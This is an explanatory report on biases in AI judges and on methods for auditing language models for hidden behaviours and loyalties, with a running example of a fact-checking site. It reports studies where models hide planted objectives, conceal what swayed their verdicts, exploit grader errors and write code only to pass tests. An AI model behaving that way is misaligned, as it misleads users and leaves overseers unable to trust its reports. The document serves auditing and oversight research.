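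Some reversals that occur when the two answers swap places are due to chance. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p, whatever the order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four older families of open models, so the order must have influenced the judges.

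An auditor can also overestimate position bias by inferring a judge's verdict before it writes an answer. Some software does this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its first token and treating the likelier one as the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs for which the judge didn't naturally begin with a verdict. Verdicts inferred this way reversed in 89.7% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full answer.

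Length bias is a preference for longer answers, even when they make the same argument as shorter ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Longer answers may be more complete, so the judges may have been right to prefer some of them. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of length bias because they lengthened only the worse answer in each pair. A small Llama model's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and fell back to 24.6% when they cut the lengthened answers to about their original length.

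Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. If Baker's staff draft statements with the model that the site uses as a judge, and Adams's staff use a different one, Baker may get better ratings because of that choice of software.

### How to tell favouritism from quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right that they are the best. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is +2 places.

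All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's self-preference was only 0.97 places, even though it ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, because the other judges also rated its answers highly. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so we don't yet know which judges were closest to expert opinion.

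Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did, although no judge was shown its own text. The judges weren't told who had written the answers, so they may have been responding to a familiar style. Each token of same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, and accounting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%.

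*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored each other's choices. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But labelling a set "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

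In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference. This may be because a judge doesn't always recognise its own product name, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own.

Hard questions can also make a judge seem to favour its own answers, because a judge that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore checks whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers a wrong answer from a similar model. Chae and colleagues report that the paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers.

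Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, offer a general method for separating these effects. Their statistical model splits a score into four parts:

score = overall average + grader's leniency + quality of the model that answered + this grader's favouritism towards this model

In an invented example, two graders from rival families score answers from two models:

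| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Grader B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Grader A is half a point more lenient than average, and model A's answers are one point better than average. Without favouritism, grader A should give model A 6 + 0.5 + 1 = 7.5. It gives 8, which is half a point more than leniency and quality explain. Grader B likewise gives model B half a point more than expected.

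The full method treats the scores from 1 to 10 as bands on a continuous scale, since the step from 9 to 10 may be bigger than the step from 5 to 6. It also gives a range of plausible values for each effect and can include length as another cause. Dubois and colleagues illustrate it with simulated data, so their results don't measure how biased real judges are.

An auditor could replace the two models with Adams and Baker to see whether one judge favours Adams more than the others do. But if every judge favours Adams equally, the method will count the favouritism as quality.

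### Do judges mention what moved them?

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of texts with invented labels. One label might say that a story dated from 1950 and the other that it dated from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the stories unchanged. If a judge chose the first story 60% of the time when its label said 2025 and 44% of the time when it said 1950, the shift was 16 percentage points. They also counted how often the judge mentioned the label in its reason. These are the results for creative writing:

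| Judge | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author (points) | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Judges may have good reason to consider some of these labels. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and an expert's answer to a factual question deserves some extra trust. Preferring a story because of its date is much harder to defend, and the judges almost never disclosed it.

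Gemma and Qwen were more open about factual questions, mentioning the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively. But their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so disclosure didn't mean that the label had less influence. A mention also didn't prove that a label mattered. Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, yet swapping the ethnicities moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them.

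The experiment used 100 pairs for each condition, and the judge models are now old. It asked for the choice first and a brief reason second, so the judges had probably made their decisions before they began to explain them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls the general problem "rationalization bias", in which a judge persuasively explains its decision by citing features that didn't cause it.

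*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI judges: Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before its verdict. Each judge rated the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. In the other three, the judge was told that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

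The judges generally became more lenient on the main set of harmful requests. In the biggest change on that set, DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of subtly harmful answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the prompt promising wide release, a fall of 9.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract links this figure to threats against the judged model, but when low scores threatened the model, the largest fall in the paper's tables for that set was 7.1 points. One would expect more caution before a release to millions, so the judges don't seem to have been weighing the consequences sensibly.

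The effect was also less consistent than the headline result suggests. On a second set of safety prompts, the published changes average close to zero for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen's verdicts became slightly stricter on average.

Gupta and colleagues report that none of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 pieces of reasoning under the three prompts acknowledged the stated consequences. They searched for keywords, so they could have missed paraphrases. But the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "permanently" and "production", and a judge discussing dangerous chemicals thousands of times would probably use one of them by chance. A count of exactly zero therefore raises doubts about whether the search worked properly. The evidence that judges leave out what influenced them is better for short reasons than for long reasoning.

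### Finding biases that nobody listed

All these experiments test for biases that the researchers already suspected. Lai and colleagues' system, BiasScope, looks for new ones by having one AI model, the "teacher", investigate another that acts as a judge:

1. The teacher starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. It rewrites the worse answers to exploit the known biases, while trying not to improve them.
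2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. BiasScope collects the judge's mistakes and asks it to explain its faulty reasoning further.
4. The teacher reads the explanations, suggests biases that might lie behind them, and merges duplicates.
5. The teacher builds each suggested bias into the wrong answers of a separate test set with known solutions. If the judge then makes more mistakes, BiasScope adds the bias to its list and begins again.

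In up to four rounds, BiasScope listed between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models. They included "novelty bias", overvaluing new or unusual information, and "exact match bias", preferring answers that repeat the wording of a source. On average, the listed biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

BiasScope probably overcounts biases, because it keeps any suggestion that raises the error rate at all, and one with no real effect would still do that about half the time by chance. Added length may also account for much of the rise in errors. In a check on two judges, the teacher's rewriting raised error rates by about 21 points, but by only 2.2 points after Lai and colleagues cut the answers to roughly their original length. They conclude that length isn't the main cause. The check can't show whether they're right, because cutting an answer may also remove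 the passage that contained the other bias.

BiasScope still uses explanations sensibly, treating them as leads and then testing whether the judge's behaviour confirms them. An auditor could do the same with the campaign site, as long as the test claims had known answers.

### What happens inside a biased judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) looked for bias in judges' activations. They first added irrelevant cues to answers and measured how seven judges' scores changed. Unfavourable cues lowered scores much more reliably than favourable ones raised them. A note saying that most earlier reviewers disliked an answer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for it by an average of 1.56 points out of 10.

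They then examined three small open models, recording the activations just before the judge gave its score. They compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue, and found the direction in which the cue shifted the activations. Each type of cue had its own directions, which became clearer in later layers.

To test whether these directions affected scores, Xu and colleagues altered the judge's activations as it scored answers. Pushing the activations in a cue's direction made the judge score an ordinary answer as if the cue were there. Pushing them the other way brought a biased score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The researchers note that this shows the directions can control scores, but not that bias normally works only through them.

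The activations also helped predict unfair scores. Given one case where a cue would lower the score and one where it wouldn't, a simple formula based on the activations told them apart 82% of the time, on types of question it hadn't been trained on. A language model that read only the text was right about 63% of the time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) similarly uses activations to predict which verdicts would reverse if the answers were swapped.

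Using these methods on the campaign site would require white-box access to the model. The formula also learned from the same kinds of cue that it later had to detect, so it might not detect favouritism towards a particular candidate. A dishonest operator who controls a model's activations could in principle use the same technique to push its scores towards Adams without writing anything in the system prompt, though Xu and colleagues didn't test political favouritism.

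### What a plausible explanation is worth

Nothing in these studies suggests that a developer wanted its judge to prefer the second answer or a story dated 2025. Such biases probably come from training and usually benefit no one, but self-preference benefits the judge's developer. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks, and in their own study OpenAI's two models had the strongest self-preference. OpenAI could gain from this without having planned it. Judges from the other three developers also favoured themselves, which makes it more likely that the bias is unintended.

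An accidentally biased judge can explain its verdicts just as a disguised advocate would. A judge swayed by a date might praise a story's vivid imagery, and one instructed to favour Adams might praise the sourcing of Adams's claims. In both cases the stated reason could be true and still have played no part in the verdict.

A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of impartiality. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the site is a disguised advocate. If a disguised advocate gives plausible explanations for 90% of its verdicts and an honest site does so for 95%, reading one should lower the estimate only to 19%:

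(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.19

(The figures are invented.) An omission is weak evidence of deception, because judges not designed to deceive also leave out what swayed them. An explanation is more useful when it contains a figure, quotation or link that a reader can check, but even a correct figure doesn't show that the site would have accepted the same evidence from Baker.

Asking a second AI to review the explanations may make things worse. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges that handle both images and text rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 with one written to persuade. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" once they saw a plausible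 explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty. A second judge should therefore rate the candidates' claims before it sees the site's reasons.

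## Can questioning and inspection uncover a hidden allegiance?

Suppose an auditor questions the campaign site's model for a week and finds no sign that it favours Adams. Either the model is fair or the auditor missed something, and the audit can't show which. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model themselves, so they know the right answer and can score how well investigators who haven't been told what it is can find it.

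*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which four teams questioned and inspected a model without being told its hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the automated graders that score answers during training. Three of the teams found the aim. But a person can take part in such an experiment only once per model, because they can't forget the answer.

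### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which they can restart from scratch as often as they like. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, and one of these, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, comes close to disguised advocacy. The team made four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to its behaviour when asked.

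The investigator could always talk to a model normally and write its system prompt. It kept a log of observations and a list of suspicions, and finished by naming up to ten possible behaviours. Another language model then checked whether any of these matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, including ordinary conversation alone, and ran the investigator 16 times with each set on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 runs.

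The investigator succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. It reliably caught models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds, because nearly every answer showed the behaviour. It often missed behaviours that depend on context, including the hidden loyalty to Russia.

The best tools raised the success rate above 50%. They use a second language model to write many varied prompts, run them all, and give the investigator all the answers. In one tool, the audited model writes the user's messages as well as its own. In another, it continues plain text outside any conversation.

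The scoring is generous because the investigator can name ten behaviours and only one has to be right. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none. A tool that made the investigator suspect everything would lose no points. So an auditor who used these tools on the campaign site and concluded that it favours Adams couldn't treat 50% as the chance of being right.

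### The model that praised only Anthropic researchers

One AuditBench model gives nothing but enthusiastic feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. If an investigator asks it to review a research plan without claiming to work at Anthropic, it gives a sensible list of strengths and weaknesses. Sending a hundred plans on different subjects wouldn't help, because the behaviour depends on the user's employer. The investigator could claim to work for different employers, but picking 20 at random from a list of 1,000 that includes Anthropic would give a 2% chance of choosing it.

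Letting the model write the user's messages narrows the search:

1. The tool sets up a conversation and has the model write what the user might say.
2. The model learned its behaviour from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it produces messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety."
3. The investigator sends these messages back as if it were the user, and the model replies with lavish praise.
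4. The investigator compares this with the ordinary feedback that other users get, and concludes that the employer makes the difference.

The last step is a swap test that changes who is asking. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another, but rarely through ordinary conversation.

The campaign site's model might similarly favour Adams only when a user mentions living in a closely fought county. An auditor could have the model write messages as a voter and check whether they repeatedly mention that county. But people can write only the user's messages in a chat window, so the auditor would need the operator's help or a copy of the model. The method might also fail if the operator had put the preference in the system prompt, because the model would not have been trained on conversations about the county.

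Researchers reported in May 2026 that black-box audits rarely detected a narrow loyalty, and that detection improved but remained low when the auditor knew the beneficiary. An auditor of the campaign site at least has a short list of possible beneficiaries.

### What inspection adds

AuditBench included four kinds of white-box tool, all of which work on a model's activations:

| Tool | How it works | How much it helped |
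|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A second language model, trained for the purpose, answers questions in plain language about the audited model's activations | The most of the four; in one group of models it beat ordinary conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering vector | The auditor adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the model in some direction, such as towards honesty, and reads the resulting answers | One type beat ordinary conversation on 6 behaviours, but the honesty type did harm |
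| Sparse autoencoder | A small network breaks the activations into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept | Occasionally |
| Logit lens | The auditor reads off which words the model is leaning towards partway through its calculations | Little |

One model criticises AI regulation when someone discusses specific legislation, but ordinary conversation almost never revealed this. The investigator then received a list of the model's most active features across 50 general prompts. The list included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", so the investigator guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation. The model's answers to follow-up questions about AI policy confirmed the guess.

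The features revealed the subject but not the model's opinion of it, so the investigator still had to ask questions. A model that was unusually keen on regulation might have had the same features active. Inspection wasn't essential either. In one set of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder led to the right answer 8 times and the activation oracle 14 times, but a black-box tool that generated varied prompts did so 15 times. Across the whole benchmark, white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models.

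Anthropic has also developed a "natural language autoencoder", which turns activations into a written description. A second component then rebuilds the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description must have captured much of the information in them.

### Why good evidence often leads nowhere

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained enough to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator.

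One reason is that investigators underused good tools. They often tried a tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation. The tools that wrote their own prompts partly solved this by running many at once.

Tools also produced false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often led to confessions of faults it didn't have, and investigators who pursued these confessions did worse than those with no special tools. An auditor who steered the campaign site's model this way might get a confession that it favours Adams. Before relying on it, the auditor should check whether the same steering would get that confession from a model known to be fair.

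Even with a genuine clue, investigators often drew the wrong conclusion. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but investigators who read summaries describing this mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems with code written only to pass the tests. Its features pointed to programming contests, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the clue.

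A political auditor would face the same difficulty. If features about tariffs kept appearing in the campaign site's model, the auditor might conclude that it favours protectionism, when it actually defends whatever Adams proposes. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor would need a case in which Adams opposed a tariff.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before someone tuned it can concentrate on what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the scores a model gives to every token that could come next. A higher score means that the model is more likely to choose the token. They run both versions on ordinary web text and subtract:

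difference = tuned model's score − original model's score

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is". The original model gives "Adams" a score of −4 and the tuned model gives it −1. Neither model would write "Adams" there, so a user wouldn't notice the 3-point rise. With the paper's suggested settings, the method finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of 30,000 points in the text, then counts how often each token appears in those lists. If "Adams" is among the most frequent, the tuning probably had something to do with Adams.

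Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open replica of the model from the 2025 game. The replica has 52 planted beliefs about what automated graders like, including that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. In a single pass, the top tokens included words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The choice of text mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

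This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but the researchers already had a list of the beliefs and were matching words to it. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model does with it, and "Adams" could indicate praise or hostility.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two other comparisons on AuditBench. One keeps only the main direction in which tuning changed the weights. It did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. The other exaggerates differences in word scores until suppressed words appear in the answers. It performed about as well and can use a model with a safety prompt for comparison instead of the original model.

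A different approach is to teach a model the behaviour one suspects and see how easily it learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on a few hundred blatant examples, but let the training change only a small random share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it openly. They measure this as a ratio:

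recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though Kane and colleagues' own test prompts didn't reveal this. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, the ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. It was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, which a large earlier search had not found in the model. Nobody had planted the false claims, so this is better evidence than most that such a method can find real hidden behaviours. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model, though the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

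An auditor could train one copy of the campaign site's model on verdicts that blatantly favour Adams, and another on verdicts that favour Baker. If the first copy learned far more easily, the auditor would have reason to suspect a hidden preference, but wouldn't know which users or questions trigger it. An accidental lean towards Adams might also produce the same result. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Each suspicion also requires its own set of examples, so checking many topics takes a lot of work.

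In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead try to make models report what they learned from tuning. The researchers trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool from earlier work.

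With the add-on, the model with 52 planted beliefs reported 16 of the behaviours but never the aim behind them, which was to please the graders. The add-on also has a high rate of false alarms. A model with nothing special to report tends to claim behaviours from the add-on's training. If the campaign site's model reported that it favoured Adams, the auditor would need to test that report before treating it as a finding.

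### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

A behaviour that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find, because they usually create it by tuning the model on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such tuning strongly biases the model's activations in ways that simple tools can detect. A leaning that develops gradually from varied training data may leave much fainter traces.

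How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily inspection can uncover it. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, some models were much harder to inspect. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41% of the time on average in these models, but only 16% of the time in a further group that had acquired it differently.

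Repeating some of the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance doesn't seem to explain the differences. The ranking of the training methods also varied between quirks. We therefore can't use a 59% success rate on AuditBench to estimate how often the same tools would succeed on a commercial chatbot, which might also recognise that it was being tested.

This objection applies less to disguised advocates than to accidental bias, because a disguised advocate's preference is itself a planted behaviour. If the campaign site's operator had hurriedly tuned a model on verdicts favouring Adams, the model might well carry the same traces as the laboratory models. A more careful operator might leave fewer traces. If the preference were only in the system prompt, the weights would be unchanged, and comparing them with the original model's would reveal nothing.

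Some researchers avoid the problem by studying behaviour they didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. Three techniques most reliably produced more truthful answers: running the model without the usual chat format, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and tuning it on general examples of honesty. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But the researchers already knew which subjects to ask about.

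Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for differences between models without specifying in advance what those differences might be. Their method compares the activations of two models from different developers and sorts their features into those they share and those only one has. When they compared Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in Qwen and one for "American exceptionalism" in Llama.

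They then suppressed and amplified each feature. Suppressing Qwen's feature led it to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying the feature led it to make strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying Llama's feature made it assert American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no noticeable effect. The evidence that the feature shapes ordinary answers is therefore much stronger for Qwen. The Qwen result also fits Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training moved an earlier Qwen model in China's favour.

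Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the method found the two features consistently, the Chinese one in all five attempts and the American one in four of five. But a comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may matter. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than a standard version did, but it usually produced more false ones too.

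The method also can't determine where a feature came from. Anthropic notes that developers may have trained these behaviours deliberately, or the behaviours may have emerged unintentionally from the data. AuditBench can't show whether an investigator could tell the difference, because every behaviour in it was intentional.

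## What can provenance prove about an evaluator?

An investigator who finds that the campaign site's model leans towards Adams still has to find out who made it lean and whether voters are using the same model. Provenance can help answer both questions, but it can't show that an evaluator is fair.

A reader who judges evaluators by provenance alone can trust the wrong one. In an invented example, one site names its owner, publishes its system prompt ("Rate each claim true or false and cite two sources") and runs a model whose files carry the developer's digital signature. All of this is accurate, but the model became biased during post-training. In a swap test, it rates claims "true" 15 percentage points more often under Adams's name than under Baker's. A second site is anonymous and publishes nothing about itself, but its ratings differ by less than one point in the same test.

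The paperwork is still useful because reporters can ask the first site's owner to explain the 15 points, and an auditor can compare the site against its signature and prompt if it changes. If the second site starts favouring Baker the day after its audit, the change may go unnoticed, and nobody will know whom to hold responsible.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
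|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and funding statement | Who is answerable, if the statement is true | Hidden backers, and whether the owner interferes | Anyone who can search company registers |
| Published system prompt | What the operator says it tells the model | Whether the service uses that prompt | Anyone can read it, but few can confirm it |
| Version history | What the operator says it changed, and when | Changes it didn't list | Anyone who saved earlier copies |
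| Training documentation | What the developer says it did | Tilts the developer missed or left out | Mostly the developer |
| Signature on model files | That these are exactly the files the key's holder signed | How the model behaves, and whether the service runs it | Anyone with the files and the public key |
| Signed record attached to content | Which key signed the content, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the content is true | Anyone with software that reads the record |

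An honest owner may not know much about its own supplier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5. Individuals who gave no clear information about themselves ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. If the campaign site bought its model from one of the other 16, its ownership page could be accurate and still not help readers find out who supplied the model.

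Version histories are easy to rewrite. In April 2026 Willison had an AI tool turn Anthropic's page of past prompts into a browsable history with fake dates on the entries. He did this to make the versions easier to compare, but an operator could use fake dates to hide when it changed a prompt. Copies that outsiders saved at the time are better evidence.

Even complete training documentation can fail to explain a model's tilt. AlDahoul and Zaki had a model's full fine-tuning data and still couldn't find the cause of its tilt. Developers may eventually be able to add certificates to such documentation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second, but it doesn't reveal what data produced the weights.

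To sign a model, a developer runs its files through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a private key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the signature would no longer match if the site's operator retrained the model to favour Adams. But it would still match if the operator added a slanted system prompt, because that leaves the files unchanged. The operator could also sign the retrained model with its own key, so a valid signature is weak evidence until the auditor knows whose it is. Signing files takes little effort and is long established in software, but it mainly helps people who download a model, since visitors to a website never receive the files.

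The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) applies the same idea to images, videos and documents. Its open standard attaches a signed record of how the content was made and edited. The coalition acknowledges that this can't establish that the content is true, that people can remove the record, and that it doesn't have to identify the person or organisation responsible. If the Kalamazoo Beacon signed all 16 of its stories about Sean McCann, readers would learn that the stories were authentic but not who paid for them.

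Signed records would be more useful for catching silent edits. If the campaign site signed each verdict, a reader who had saved one could prove that the site later changed it.

### What developers publish, and what the law requires

Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the core instructions for its Claude apps, but for current models it includes only the version Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with web search. The published prompts also don't apply to businesses that connect to Claude directly, as the campaign site would. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) is a dated history of changes to the apps, but the November entries include product features, such as a meeting assistant, that don't show how Claude handles politics.

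xAI still publishes Grok's prompts. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with releasing them regularly, and found that OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their leading chatbots. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat prompts. This suggests that OpenAI and Google had not changed their practice, but it conflicts with the institute's finding about xAI. Willison may not have counted xAI's collection, which he had earlier found to be incomplete. OpenAI does publish the general rules it wants ChatGPT to follow.

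EU law mostly requires companies to disclose that something is AI. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark its output in machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if it had no human review or editorial control (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). The rules cover firms that build on another company's model (Paul, Weiss, *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*).

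A European version of the campaign site would therefore have to label its automatic ratings as AI-written. But none of the duties the Commission lists under Article 50 would require the site to publish its prompt or name its funders. Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their models' training content.

The US neutrality rules apply only to what the federal government buys. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to ask vendors for "model, system, and/or data cards", which summarise a model's training, known risks and test scores. Agencies may also ask what a reseller has changed and whether anyone altered the model to satisfy a foreign government. The answers could help identify a disguised advocate, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish them. An article in Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors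 evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration's right to run its own tests partly addresses this criticism. A June 2026 draft of its contract clause would let it run them unannounced and keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

### Is the service running the model it names?

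An operator could give auditors a fair model and use a different one to answer voters. More often, a service substitutes a cheaper model to save money, or changes the model by mistake. Outsiders can look for such changes by comparing the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models differed from those of Meta's original weights by more than chance would explain. The test cost less than $1 per service and found a difference in eleven of them. Those eleven may not have swapped the model, because compressing a model's weights to save money also changes its answers.

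Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed model such as GPT-5, so to check a reseller they must compare its service with the developer's own. Zhang and colleagues did this for 24 combinations of reseller and model, and 11 failed an identity test. Two services sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which cost-cutting probably doesn't explain. The researchers say a mismatch doesn't establish intent. In a trial where they knew the right answers, the identity test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

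Passing the test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time.

### A comparison step by step

It is harder to catch a service that substitutes another model for only some of its answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. Here is how an auditor would check a service that says it runs Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B:

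1. The auditor sends the service 200 ordinary prompts and collects the answers.
2. The auditor runs a genuine copy of Qwen over each answer and measures how surprising the model finds the text. The score compares this with the surprise the model would expect from its own writing:

   score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

To take invented numbers, if the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation is 6 and the actual surprise is 61, the score is (61 − 40) / 6 = 3.5. Honest services use different settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The auditor therefore finds the one temperature that brings the 200 scores closest to zero overall, rescores the answers at that temperature, and counts those that still score above 3. Six or more would flag the service, because at least 95% of simulated honest audits produced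 five or fewer under each of 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers tried this with real answers from other models replacing about one in ten of Qwen's:

| Model that secretly answered 10% of requests | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
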